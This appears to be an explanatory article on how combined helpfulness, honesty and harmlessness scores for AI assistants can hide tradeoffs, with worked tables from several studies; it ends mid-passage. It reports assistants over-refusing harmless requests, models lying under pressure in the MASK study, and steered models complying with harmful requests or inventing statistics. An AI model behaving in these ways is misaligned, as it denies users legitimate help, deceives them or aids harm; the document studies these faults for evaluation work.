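# Combined scores for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the tradeoffs they can hide

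## The three properties and the ways they are merged into one score

An AI assistant is a large language model trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks for people. Since 2021, many researchers and companies have judged assistants by three properties, often abbreviated HHH: helpfulness (how well an answer does what the user needs), honesty (whether the model says what it believes and does not mislead about itself or the world) and harmlessness (whether it avoids producing dangerous, abusive or illegal content). Evaluators often merge the three into one score by averaging benchmark results, asking a grader for an overall verdict, or training a scoring model on people's choices between answers. A combined score makes ranking easy, but it can stay the same while one property improves and another gets worse, so someone who sees only that score can mistake two quite different assistants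 for equals.

### Where the three words come from

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) defined an AI as "aligned" if it is helpful, honest and harmless. The researchers, at Anthropic, which now makes the Claude models, chose these words because they are easy to remember and seemed to cover most of what people want from an assistant.

Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness each mean more for an AI assistant than they do in everyday speech. A helpful assistant attempts the task concisely, asks for missing details and redirects ill-informed requests, for example by suggesting a better approach to someone who wants to build a website in assembly language. An honest assistant gives accurate information with appropriate confidence, so it should be right 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% sure. It is also honest about its own abilities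 and, as far as it can be, about its internal state. A harmless assistant avoids offensive or discriminatory language, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts and takes care when giving sensitive advice.

Askell and colleagues expected helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to conflict. Some conflicts involve a single user, as when an honest answer hurts that person's feelings. Others are between people, as when helping one person build a bomb endangers others. They also considered an argument that would make merging the properties natural. If being harmed is never in a person's interest, and withholding a benefit always counts as harm, then helpfulness and harmlessness are the same condition, and honesty follows from it insofar as people value honesty. On that view, the single-user conflicts are only superficial. Askell and colleagues kept three terms anyway, for the practical reason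 that honesty is distinct enough to need separate attention. The same reasoning applies to scores, because an evaluator who wants to repair a fault has to know which property failed, even if one ideal underlies all three.

The meanings of these terms have since drifted. In *Prioritization First, Principles Second*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025) list seven definitions of helpfulness from different fields, ranging from a measured gain in a user's task performance to the human effort a robot saves. They also find honesty defined in two ways, as admitting what the model does not know and as staying objective instead of flattering the user. For conflicts between the properties, they propose a priority order that depends on the situation, such as harmlessness first in education and helpfulness first in creative work. A developer would maximize the first property in the order and use the second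 only to choose among models that tie on the first. In a weighted average, by contrast, a large enough gain on one property can offset a loss on any other.

### The first comparison test

Along with the definitions, Askell and colleagues wrote a test of roughly two hundred comparisons, about fifty each for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a category labeled "other". Each comparison consists of a request and two ready-made answers, one better than the other. For each answer *a* to a request *q*, they used the model's probabilities to compute log[P(a|q)/P(a)], which measures how much the request raises the probability of the answer. This score is useful when the two answers differ greatly in length. They reported overall accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the better answer scored higher, and also plotted accuracy by category.

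The test later joined BIG-bench, a public collection of tasks for language models. *AI as Decision-Maker* (2024) lists 61 comparisons for honesty, 59 for helpfulness and 58 for harmlessness in that version's three named categories. If all 178 count equally, a model that gets ten more honesty comparisons right and ten more harmlessness comparisons wrong keeps the same overall accuracy. The Russian benchmark suite MERA includes a translation of these 178 comparisons, and *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) reports results on a "Combined HHH" set of 438 comparisons that also reuses material from the test.

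The test measures whether a model can recognize the better of two given answers, and a model that can do this may still write a bad answer itself. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that the honesty items mixed several qualities. The items rewarded accuracy, expressions of humility and a readiness to point to a better source, but did not account for what the model itself knew. The models of 2021 did best in the honesty category, which the researchers found "a bit ironic" because the same models made things up in conversation.

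### Training on people's choices

Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. They then fine-tune it, which means that they train it further on chosen examples or feedback. One common kind of feedback is preference data: pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a mark on the one that a person judged better. From many such pairs the developer trains a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a number *r*. The gap between two numbers predicts which answer people will prefer:

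P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

A one-point lead means a 73% chance of winning. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human graders are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use an LLM judge, a language model that reads an answer and grading instructions and returns a grade or a choice.

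Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied this procedure at Anthropic to models of up to 52 billion parameters. They gathered two sets of preference data. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the better answer. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into bad behavior and chose the more harmful answer, which the researchers then used as the rejected answer in training.

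The researchers trained reward models on mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data, from all of one to all of the other in steps of ten percentage points, and held the total at 42,000 comparisons. A model trained on only one kind of data did significantly worse than chance on the other. Guessing gets half the pairs right, so what the model had learned led it to choose the wrong answer in most pairs. This is probably because when someone asks for help with a bank robbery, for example, the answer that looks more helpful is usually the more harmful one.

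Mixed data largely fixed this, and the problem was smaller in bigger models. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on harmlessness tenfold, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in the largest model.

The tension also appeared in the assistants' replies. Some early versions recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to over-optimizing for harmlessness, since a reply like "I can't answer that" is easy to learn and probably earns a very good harmlessness score. The result is over-refusal, where an assistant declines harmless requests. The data were partly to blame, because workers who always picked the more harmful answer never showed the model what an excellent reply to a dangerous request looks like. The 2022 finding therefore comes from one way of collecting data and from models that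 are small by present standards, and the tension was already weaker in the larger of those models.

Bai and colleagues did not focus explicitly on honesty, because they expected other techniques to work better for it. They told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The workers often preferred answers with web links that did not work. The helpfulness label therefore partly reflected honesty, to an unknown degree.

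The reward model scored 86% on the HHH comparison test, above the mean human score of 75% that another group had reported. This combined score doesn't show that the model's three confident errors were all failures of honesty. In the worst error, a person asks how US presidential elections work. The better answer admits ignorance and suggests a search, but the reward model strongly preferred a fluent answer that was partly wrong. That answer gives the total number of electors as 270, which is actually the majority a candidate needs out of 538. Three errors are weak evidence, especially since Anthropic staff wrote the bad answer in the worst case by hand and the reward model had trained only on answers from models.

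### Honesty and truthfulness

Truthfulness means that what a model says is correct. Suppose two assistants both state that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The first has learned this mistake and repeats it however anyone asks, so it is sincere but wrong. The second answers "Canberra" to a plain question but writes "Sydney" in a brochure for a client who wants it to be true. A test that checks only whether the statement is correct gives both the same score, even though the first assistant needs better information and the second states a falsehood despite knowing the answer.

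In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure honesty separately from accuracy. They wrote prompts that give a model a reason to state something false, such as a request for a misleading press statement. Separately, they ask the same model about the same fact three times in neutral terms, with two further indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. A consistent neutral answer counts as the model's belief. An LLM judge identifies the claim in each reply, and a program compares the claims. The model counts as lying if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, and as inaccurate if its belief contradicts the facts. On a sample of 150 examples, the automated result agreed with hand labels 86.4% of the time.

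Among 27 models from early 2025, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs but to be less honest (rank correlations of 0.87 and −0.60). A truthfulness test used to measure honesty would therefore have tended to give the largest models the highest scores, even though they were, if anything, less honest. The honesty measure does not count evasion as lying, so an assistant that never commits itself would get a perfect score but be of little use. No model that Ren and colleagues show was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, although two of them, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lied in fewer than a third.

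Researchers still measure truthfulness in place of honesty. *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* (2026) measures helpfulness with Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses; harmlessness with BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers that covers 14 categories of harm; and honesty with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions with correct and incorrect answers. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats plausible falsehoods, but not whether the model believes them, so its "honesty" score measures truthfulness.

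### Four ways of merging

The most familiar method is to average benchmark scores. Suppose a model scores 70 for helpfulness, 80 for honesty and 90 for harmlessness, and after fine-tuning it scores 85, 65 and 90. Both averages are 80, which hides the 15-point fall in honesty. Because the three scores exist before they are averaged, an evaluator can restore the lost information by publishing them. Some formulas also combine measurements within a single property. *We Think, Therefore We Align LLMs to Helpful, Harmless and Honest* (2025) computes honesty as the share of truthful answers times the share of informative ones, so a model that is 90% truthful and 50% informative gets the same honesty score as one that is 50% truthful and 90% informative.

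With a holistic verdict, information is lost earlier, when a person or an LLM judge reads an answer and gives it a single grade for everything. For example, a gardener who asks about a mushroom on the lawn might get one reply that is correct but curt and another that is friendly and detailed but names the wrong species. A judge might give each six out of ten. Because the judge recorded no separate score for truthfulness, the only way to get one is to grade the replies again.

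Even a verdict on a single property can merge several judgments into one. A judge prompt in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) covers whether a response is offensive, aids a dangerous or illegal act, or gives sensitive advice carelessly, but allows only a single yes or no. A "yes" could therefore mean that the response contains a slur or that it gives rash medical advice.

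A single-pass rubric, in which the judge scores each property separately but in one call, can still hide a weakness. Suppose an answer is excellent except for one invented reference. A judge rating only honesty would give it 4 out of 10. In the single pass it gets 9 for helpfulness, 8 for honesty and 9 for harmlessness, because the good overall impression raises the honesty score, which is known as a halo effect. The distortion happens during grading, so a reader who sees three separate scores has no reason to suspect it. Finding out how large such errors are in practice requires experiments on judges.

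The last method records only which answer a rater preferred. Suppose a rater compares two answers about a drug's side effects. Answer A is fuller but contains a made-up statistic, answer B is shorter and sound, and the rater prefers A. The stored label is "A beats B", without the reason. Bai and colleagues also dropped the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally, regardless of how strongly the rater felt. A reward model trained on thousands of such labels then gives each answer a single score, and training pushes the assistant toward answers that score higher. The other three methods can mislead a reader about a model, but this one can change the model itself, because the assistant learns from the merged score.

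A preference label also doesn't record how good the preferred answer was. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, examined about 4,200 answers that Anthropic's crowdworkers had preferred as the less harmful of two. They judged 43.7% of these to be harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for instance by writing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the assistant refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Data collectors can avoid some of this loss of information by labelling properties separately. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) describes a Peking University dataset in which annotators marked the "more helpful" and the "safer" answer separately, in addition to a general preference.

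### When a combined score hides a tradeoff

A tradeoff is a change to a model, or a difference between two models, that improves one property and worsens another. A combined score hides the tradeoff when at least one property rises and at least one falls, each by more than the measurement error, but the combined score changes so little that a reader would call the two models equal. In the example of the average, helpfulness rose by 15 points, honesty fell by 15 and the combined score stayed the same.

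A large gain in helpfulness can also outweigh a smaller loss of honesty, so that the combined score shows only an improvement. To detect either case, an evaluator has to measure each property separately on the same two models, and measure honesty with something other than a test of factual knowledge.

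## What an average of the three can and cannot show

*H3Fusion* (Tekin, Ilhan and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of its helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness scores alongside the scores themselves, so a reader can check what the average leaves out. The researchers, at Georgia Tech, fine-tuned three copies of Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta. One copy learned from helpful answers to ordinary instructions, one from safe answers to dangerous questions, and one from correct answers to half of the TruthfulQA questions. They then combined the copies in three ways. The most successful was a "mixture of experts", a single network that holds parts of all three copies and a small router that picks which parts to use.

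Each model received three scores:

- Helpfulness is a win rate, the share of 805 instructions on which GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.
- Harmlessness appears as a flagged rate, the share of answers to 1,000 dangerous questions that a moderation model assigned to some category of harm. Lower is better.
- Truthfulness, in place of honesty, is again the truthful share times the informative share, here on the other 409 TruthfulQA questions.

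The combined score is

average = (win rate + truthfulness − flagged rate) / 3

The results of Tekin and colleagues, in percent, were:

| Model | Win rate | Truthfulness | Flagged rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 13.79 | 18.82 | 42.00 | −3.13 |
| Helpful | 66.52 | 26.89 | 46.00 | 15.80 |
| Safe | 59.86 | 32.03 | 33.00 | 19.63 |
| Truthful | 6.80 | 41.10 | 3.20 | 14.90 |
| Fusion by summary | 12.00 | 30.91 | 10.20 | 10.90 |
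| Fusion by prompt | 44.00 | 31.08 | 26.40 | 16.23 |
| Mixture of experts | 80.00 | 41.73 | 28.80 | 30.98 |

The helpful model's average is (66.52 + 26.89 − 46.00) / 3 = 15.80, and the truthful model's is (6.80 + 41.10 − 3.20) / 3 = 14.90. The gap of 0.90 is smaller than the sampling error of roughly 1.4 points for tests of these sizes, so the averages alone don't show a difference between the models. But the helpful model wins two thirds of its comparisons and gives a harmful answer to almost half of the dangerous questions. The truthful model wins about one comparison in fifteen (it answered a user's request for help with handwriting with "I have no comment") and gives a harmful answer to about one dangerous question in thirty.

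Small changes in the weights can also reverse the order of the two models. Before the division by three, the helpful model leads by 47.41 to 44.70, or 2.71 points. The flagged rates differ by 42.80 points, so raising the weight on safety by a little over 6% (2.71 / 42.80 = 0.063) reverses the order. Cutting the weight on helpfulness by 5% does the same. An argument for equal weights is unlikely to be precise enough to rule out changes that small.

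### Weights as prices

The *H3Fusion* average is a case of the weighted sum. If a model has scores x₁, x₂ and so on, all written so that higher is better, then

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where the weights w are zero or more and usually add up to one. To put the *H3Fusion* scores in this form, replace the flagged rate with a harmlessness score of 100 minus the flagged rate. The published average is then the plain average of three scores, minus a constant of 33.3.

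The constant does not change the order of the models, but it distorts percentage improvements. The mixture of experts scores 11.35 points higher than the safe model, the best of the three single-purpose copies. That is a 58% improvement on the published scale and a 21% improvement on the plain average. The conference version of *H3Fusion* (Tekin, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the lead as 11.37%, which is evidently a difference in points.

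On a chart with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical, all models with the same truthfulness and the same S lie on a straight line with slope −w(helpfulness) / w(harmlessness). This line of equal score becomes a plane when truthfulness also varies. The slope determines how much helpfulness a model must gain to make up for a lost point of harmlessness. With equal weights, the model must gain one point.

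The helpful and truthful models have almost the same average score. The helpful model's win rate is 59.72 points higher, but its harmlessness score is 42.80 points lower and its truthfulness score is 14.21 points lower. It wins on about 480 more of the 805 ordinary instructions and gives harmful answers to 428 more of the 1,000 dangerous questions.

Gains and losses cancel like this only when w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + w₃Δ₃ is close to zero, where each Δ is the change in one score and each w is its weight. Most large changes do not meet this condition. The mixture of experts is far more helpful than the truthful model and far less safe, but its average is 16 points higher. The truthful model would come out ahead only if safety had more than 2.9 times the weight of each other score. A lopsided tradeoff therefore does move the average. The average also rises by 18 points from the untuned model to the truthful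 one, while the win rate falls by half.

Elsewhere, a gain on one measure does nearly cancel a loss on another. *Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2025) uses the same formula to score its system, TrinityX. Two versions of TrinityX, both tuned for honesty, have averages of 48.69 and 48.91. The first, built on Llama 2, has a flagged rate of 2.13% and a truthfulness of 63.01%. The second, built on a DeepSeek model, has a flagged rate of 31.44% and a truthfulness of 87.88%. The table they come from has 23 rows, so a few near ties are expected, and this pair is little evidence of how common hidden tradeoffs are, but it does show that a tradeoff can go unnoticed at the top of a ranking.

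### Comparing models without fixed weights

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every property and better on at least one. No choice of positive weights can reverse that ranking. The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto front. In the *H3Fusion* table, the mixture of experts dominates the untuned, helpful and safe models. The other four models make up the front, since switching from any of them to another means doing worse on at least one property.

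The front shows every tradeoff, but it often leaves too many candidates. Researchers who compare training methods sometimes reduce the front to a single number again. *Beyond Compromise* (2026), which trains models for different mixes of helpfulness and harmlessness, reports the hypervolume of each method's front, which is the area (or, with more properties, the volume) between the front and a fixed reference point. A larger hypervolume means a better range of options, but two fronts with different shapes can have the same hypervolume.

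Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, propose that an evaluator state which weights are acceptable and then compute the smallest and largest possible difference between two models. The result supports a winner only if every acceptable weighting favors it. If each of the three properties must get at least a quarter of the total weight, the helpful model's lead over the truthful one ranges from −10.0 to +15.6 points, so neither is a supported winner. Under the same condition, the mixture of experts leads the helpful model by 14.8 to 15.7 points, so it wins under every acceptable weighting.

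Narrowing the range of acceptable weights settles more cases, but less reliably. Pan and colleagues tested this on HUMAINE, a set of human ratings, by comparing the verdicts with the raters' own overall choices. Partial limits on the weights raised the share of pairs settled by 2.5 percentage points over dominance alone. The verdicts on those extra pairs differed from the raters' choices 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for dominance. Both rates are low, so a rough statement of priorities may be good enough for many purposes.

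A model can also be on the front and never have the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. The point nine tenths of the way from the truthful model to the mixture of experts has a win rate of 72.7, a truthfulness of 41.7 and a flagged rate of 26.2, all better than those of the fusion by prompt (44.00, 31.08 and 26.40). Because a weighted sum is linear, at least one of the two end models must score at least as high as that point, and therefore higher than the fusion by prompt. The same argument applies to the fusion by summary.

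### Faults that enter before the averaging

The TrinityX table also includes rival methods with missing scores, and its averages count the blanks as zeros. One of these methods, RAHF, has a single score of 87.44 and an average of 29.14, which is 87.44 divided by three. Another, Aligner, has a win rate of 25.40, a flagged rate of 7.20 and an average of 6.06, which is (25.40 − 7.20) / 3. Zero is the worst possible win rate but the best possible flagged rate, so counting blanks as zeros hurts RAHF on one property and helps it on another. With two scores unknown, RAHF's true average could be anywhere from −4.2 to 62.5. That range includes every other average in the table, so RAHF has no meaningful rank.

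Kashyap and colleagues also put the 87.44 in the wrong column. They list it under truthfulness, but in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering* (2023), which introduced RAHF, it is a win rate against text-davinci-003, which measures helpfulness. RAHF's TruthfulQA score in that paper was 52.34, on a different scoring scheme.

*When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead*, a 2026 paper by the same three researchers about a system called AlignX, keeps the average and repeats these rows. It also counts a truthfulness score of 89.10 as a win over RAHF's 87.44, which compares a result on TruthfulQA with a win rate on ordinary instructions. These mistakes are separate from the question of tradeoffs, but a single column of averages makes them easy to miss. The separate scores allow a reader to find them, and also to see that the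 four printed averages in a second *H3Fusion* table are 0.3 to 0.6 points lower than the formula gives.

Another fault of the average is that properties with a wider spread of scores have more influence on the ranking. Across the seven *H3Fusion* models, win rates span 73 points, flagged rates 43 and truthfulness only 23, so equal weights give helpfulness about three times as much influence as truthfulness. If an evaluator rescales each property so that the worst of the seven models gets 0 and the best gets 100, the truthful model averages 65.8 and the helpful one 38.9. Their near tie before rescaling was therefore partly a result of the units. The drawback of rescaling is that scores can change whenever someone adds or removes a model.

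When two scores rise and fall together, an average that gives both a large weight counts nearly the same thing twice. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) combines six measures of how well models reason and finds a correlation of 0.93 between two of them, correctness and consistency. To avoid double counting, its accuracy-focused weighting gives correctness 0.50 and consistency 0.10. An average of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness would have the same problem if, for example, a habit of refusing improved two of the scores.

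The separate scores have faults too. The moderation model in *H3Fusion* reads only the answer, so it finds little to flag when a model says little. Tekin and colleagues noticed this and described their truthful model as very cautious, safe and unhelpful. The fusion by summary also has a low flagged rate, though its sample answers are partly gibberish. A model that answered everything with "I have no comment" would win no comparisons, give no harmful answers and score zero for truthfulness, because none of its answers would be informative. Its average would be 0, which is higher than the untuned model's −3.13. The average still handles the truthful model better than the flagged rate alone, because the model's low win rate pulls the average down. An evaluator who reports harmlessness separately also needs a measure of over-refusal.

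The truthfulness score has a similar weakness. Suppose a model declines half of the questions and answers the other half with detailed falsehoods. Half of its answers are truthful and the other half are informative, so the product is 25%, although no answer is both. Tekin and colleagues describe the product as the share of answers with both qualities, which is correct only if the two qualities are statistically independent.

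### The best case for one number

People who have to pick a model need some way to rank the candidates, and anyone who picks one from a table of separate scores is weighing the properties anyway. A formula at least puts the weights on paper. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, do this well. They compare training methods that defend a model against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. Their score is

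tradeoff score = λ × attack success rate + (1 − λ) × over-refusal rate

A lower score is better. The researchers set λ to 0.5 because they consider safety and usability equally important. They suggest 0.7 to 0.9 for settings such as healthcare, and 0.3 to 0.5 for coding assistants and creative tools.

Zhang and colleagues also publish both rates, so anyone can redo the ranking with a different λ. On a Mistral model, two earlier defenses, NPO and TA, are almost tied at λ = 0.5, with scores of 36.82 and 36.86 (lower is better). NPO lets through 5.33% of attacks and refuses 68.31% of the harmless prompts in three deliberately difficult test sets, while TA lets through 12.97% and refuses 60.74%. At λ = 0.8, NPO clearly wins, with 17.9 against 22.5, and at 0.3 TA wins. The defense that the paper proposes is the best of eight on this model at 0.5, but only fifth at 0.9, the top of the paper's range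 for healthcare.

*aiXamine* (2026), which presents a test suite for safety, security and privacy, objects that a single ranking implicitly treats every property as equally important. Stating the weights openly answers part of this objection.

A developer can also check whether a ranking depends on the formula, since one that holds up under several formulas deserves more trust. *MoMHa* (2026) optimizes the software around a language model, and its main score multiplies accuracy by safety and divides by the logarithm of the amount of text processed. After reviewers questioned this formula, the researchers ranked the systems again using several weighted sums, a plain product and a count based on dominance. Their system stayed first on artificial tasks and in the top three on realistic ones.

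The most developed defense of a single number comes from Steinle (2025), in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*. Steinle, a researcher at the nonprofit MITRE Corporation, accepts that a plain average ignores what users want, but thinks that the Pareto front is too indecisive to replace it. The proposed method is called preference sampling, and it works like a large hiring panel whose members have different priorities:

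1. Put every model's scores on a common scale on which higher is better.
2. Describe the user's priorities with one positive number per property. The numbers 1, 1, 1 mean that every mix of weights is equally likely, and 5, 3, 3 express a moderately confident preference for the first property.
3. Draw thousands of sets of weights at random from the Dirichlet distribution with those numbers. Each set adds up to one.
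4. For each set, compute every model's weighted sum and record the winner.
5. Give each model a final score equal to the share of draws that it won.

Steinle applied this to two public test suites, TrustLLM, with six properties, and DecodingTrust, with eight. Neither suite has helpfulness as a main property, although both cover several kinds of safety. The Pareto front removed ten of the 21 models in TrustLLM but only one of the eight in DecodingTrust. Preference sampling always produced a winner, and the winner changed sensibly with the priorities. GPT-4 won on both suites when robustness mattered most, and Llama 2 won on both when privacy did.

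The *H3Fusion* scores allow a test of what this method preserves. With three properties, all possible weights form a triangle with one corner for each property, and the helpful model beats the truthful one in the region around the helpfulness corner. That region covers

59.72 / (59.72 + 42.80) × 59.72 / (59.72 + 14.21) = 0.583 × 0.808 = 0.47

of the triangle. The helpful model therefore wins 47% of the draws and the truthful model 53%, the reverse of their order under the average. The result has a clear meaning, which is that the choice between them depends almost entirely on the user's priorities. The average cannot express this.

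Preference sampling, however, does not show the size of the tradeoff. If all three differences between the models were a hundred times smaller, the win rates would differ by 0.6 points and the flagged rates by 0.4. The models would be nearly identical, but the shares would still be 47% and 53%.

It also counts only first places. Among all seven *H3Fusion* models, the mixture of experts wins about 75% of the draws and the truthful model 25%. The other five get zero, so the safe model, which has the second-best average, looks no better than the untuned one. Similarly, in TrustLLM, the model Ernie ranked second of 21 by average but won almost no draws, while Open Assistant, which ranked 17th, won 9.8%. Part of that shift arose because Steinle also computed the six property scores by sampling. Steinle acknowledges that the method may treat frequent runners-up unfairly, and that a model's score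 depends on which rivals are in the comparison.

Some models on a Pareto front, such as the fusion by prompt, cannot win under any weights, which weakens one of Steinle's arguments against the front. In up to 100 million draws, only five of the 11 models on TrustLLM's front and four of the seven on DecodingTrust's ever won. Steinle infers that the others suit only an exceptionally narrow set of preferences, and expects that all of them would win with unlimited draws. But models that cannot win under any weights lose because the method adds up weighted scores, and a user who insists on a minimum level for each property could still prefer one of them.

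### The minimum, the geometric mean and floors

Other formulas make it harder for a strong property to pay for a weak one. The minimum counts only a model's worst score. The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the root, here the cube root, so a score near zero drags down the whole result. Both need scores that run in the same direction and have a sensible zero, so harmlessness is again 100 minus the flagged rate. The *H3Fusion* results then become:

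| Model | Average | Minimum | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | −3.13 | 13.79 | 24.7 |
| Helpful | 15.80 | 26.89 | 45.9 |
| Safe | 19.63 | 32.03 | 50.5 |
| Truthful | 14.90 | 6.80 | 30.0 |
| Fusion by summary | 10.90 | 12.00 | 32.2 |
| Fusion by prompt | 16.23 | 31.08 | 46.5 |
| Mixture of experts | 30.98 | 41.73 | 61.9 |

Both alternatives break the tie between the helpful and truthful models in favor of the helpful one, because the truthful model's win rate is so low. That ranking is debatable, since the helpful model answers almost half of the dangerous questions harmfully. Both formulas penalize a win rate of 7% more than a harmlessness of 54%, but these percentages measure different things. A harmlessness of 50% would be alarming, while a model with a win rate of 50% is about as good as text-davinci-003.

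The minimum can also hide large changes in the other scores. The mixture of experts scores lowest on truthfulness, at 41.73, so its flagged rate could double from 28.8% to 57.6% without changing the minimum. The geometric mean depends on every score, but changes in harm have little effect on it when harm is rare. If a model's flagged rate rises from 2% to 4%, it gives twice as many harmful answers, but its geometric mean falls by less than 1%.

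Neither the geometric mean nor the minimum exposes the tradeoff at the top of the TrinityX table. The version with a flagged rate of 2.13% has a geometric mean of 80.8 and a minimum of 63.0, while the version with a flagged rate of 31.44% has a geometric mean of 81.6 and a minimum of 68.6. The version that gives a harmful answer to nearly a third of the dangerous questions therefore scores slightly higher on both. Any formula that turns three scores into one can give very different models the same score, and the choice of formula determines which tradeoffs are hidden.

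Unlike an average, a floor rules out any model that misses it, however good the model's other scores are. Steinle accepts that some settings call for such limits, and gives the example of an intrusion alarm that is perfectly accurate but comes too late. If a developer allows a flagged rate of at most 30% and then picks the model with the highest win rate, it would choose the mixture of experts. If the limit is 10%, only the truthful model is left, and if the developer also requires a win rate of at least 50%, no model qualifies. That result is useful, and an average can't give it because an average always puts some model first.

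The developer still has to decide where to set the floors, and a small difference at the boundary can matter too much. The fusion by summary has a flagged rate of 10.2%, which is 0.2 points over the 10% limit. The sampling error on 1,000 questions is about one point, so the test cannot establish whether the model's true rate exceeds the limit.

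## Training experiments in which honesty and harmlessness move apart

The single-property models of *H3Fusion* learned from different data, so the gaps between them do not show what happens when a developer makes one assistant more truthful. To find out, researchers have to change a model and measure its honesty and harmlessness before and after. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues did this in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open assistant from Meta. When they pushed the model toward true answers, it complied with more harmful requests.

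The experiments started with two existing methods that adjust a model's internal activity while it writes. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) strengthens activity associated with true answers in certain attention heads, small components that relate the words of a text to one another. TruthX uses a second, smaller network to learn a "truthful" direction in the model's internal activity and shifts the model along it. Both methods raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, but they also raised the attack success rate, here the share of harmful requests that draw an unsafe answer. This rate rose on both AdvBench, a test set of about 500 requests, and StrongREJECT, which has about 300.

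Mahmoud and colleagues also applied ITI to three older Llama 2 chat models. The steered models gave unsafe answers to 26.0% of the AdvBench requests at 7 billion parameters, 8.9% at 13 billion and 20.6% at 70 billion. The researchers interpret these results as the same trend at larger scale, but they don't report rates for the unsteered models alongside them, so readers can't tell how many of the unsafe answers were due to ITI.

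### Steering toward truth, one step at a time

For finer control, the researchers trained a tiny add-on to the network on TruthfulQA questions paired with wrong answers, which gave them a single direction in the model's internal activity that leads to false answers. A coefficient sets how strongly they push the model along that direction. Positive values push it toward false answers, negative values push it toward true ones, and zero leaves it unchanged. They measured accuracy on held-out TruthfulQA questions.

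The first three results columns below are percentages from Mahmoud and colleagues. The last column, which they do not report, is an equal-weight average of accuracy and safety: (accuracy + 100 − AdvBench attack success rate) / 2.

| Coefficient | TruthfulQA accuracy | AdvBench attack success | StrongREJECT attack success | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 10.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 55.3 |
| 0 | 14.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 56.8 |
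| −1 | 13.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 56.3 |
| −2 | 15.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 56.7 |
| −3 | 20.2 | 27.9 | 40.9 | 46.2 |
| −4 | 23.0 | 68.7 | 61.3 | 27.2 |
| −5 | 26.1 | 74.8 | 66.5 | 25.7 |

At the strongest setting, accuracy on TruthfulQA is almost twice that of the unchanged model, but the attack success rate on AdvBench has risen from 0.8% to 74.8%. Someone who looked only at TruthfulQA would therefore choose the version with the highest attack success rate. At −1, the mildest setting, accuracy falls slightly and the attack success rate rises slightly. Most of the increase in attack success comes between −2 and −4, where the rate rises by 66.5 percentage points and accuracy rises by 7.4.

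The large tradeoffs are clear in the average, which drops by more than half. The strongest setting would match the unchanged model only if accuracy had 86% of the total weight (74.0 / (74.0 + 11.7)). At −2, however, the average differs by only 0.1 from its value at zero, because accuracy rises by 1.2 points and the attack success rate by 1.4. The model complies with about 11 of 500 harmful requests at −2, compared with 4 at zero.

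Even this is a weak example of a hidden tradeoff. The sampling error for accuracy would be about 1.2 points on all 817 TruthfulQA questions and is larger on a held-out part, so the gain at −2 could be chance. The loss of safety is more credible because it also appears on StrongREJECT, where the rate rises from about 1 in 300 requests to about 8 in 300. The average at −2 probably hides a small loss of safety, with no clear gain in truthfulness.

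At the strong settings, the model may have refused less because steering damaged it in general, rather than because of the particular direction used. Some sample answers from the steered model open with fragments such as "I'm't", and Mahmoud and colleagues did not measure helpfulness or fluency in this experiment. Steering equally hard in random directions would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the experiment doesn't include that comparison.

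Higher accuracy on TruthfulQA also doesn't guarantee truthful answers elsewhere. To illustrate the tradeoff, the researchers show a refusal to discuss crime rates next to a "truthful" response that gives rates for six groups. All six numbers end in 44.6 or 44.9, which suggests the model made them up.

### The proposed cause and the remedy

Mahmoud and colleagues think that truthfulness and refusal conflict because they depend on some of the same components. A single attention head often takes part in several unrelated behaviors. The researchers estimated how much each head contributes to false answers and to refusals, and found a notable overlap. Steering toward truth weakened the heads that promote false answers, including some that also promote refusals. Interfering with the shared heads made the model less safe, which confirms that they matter for refusal but doesn't establish that the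 overlap explains the whole effect of steering.

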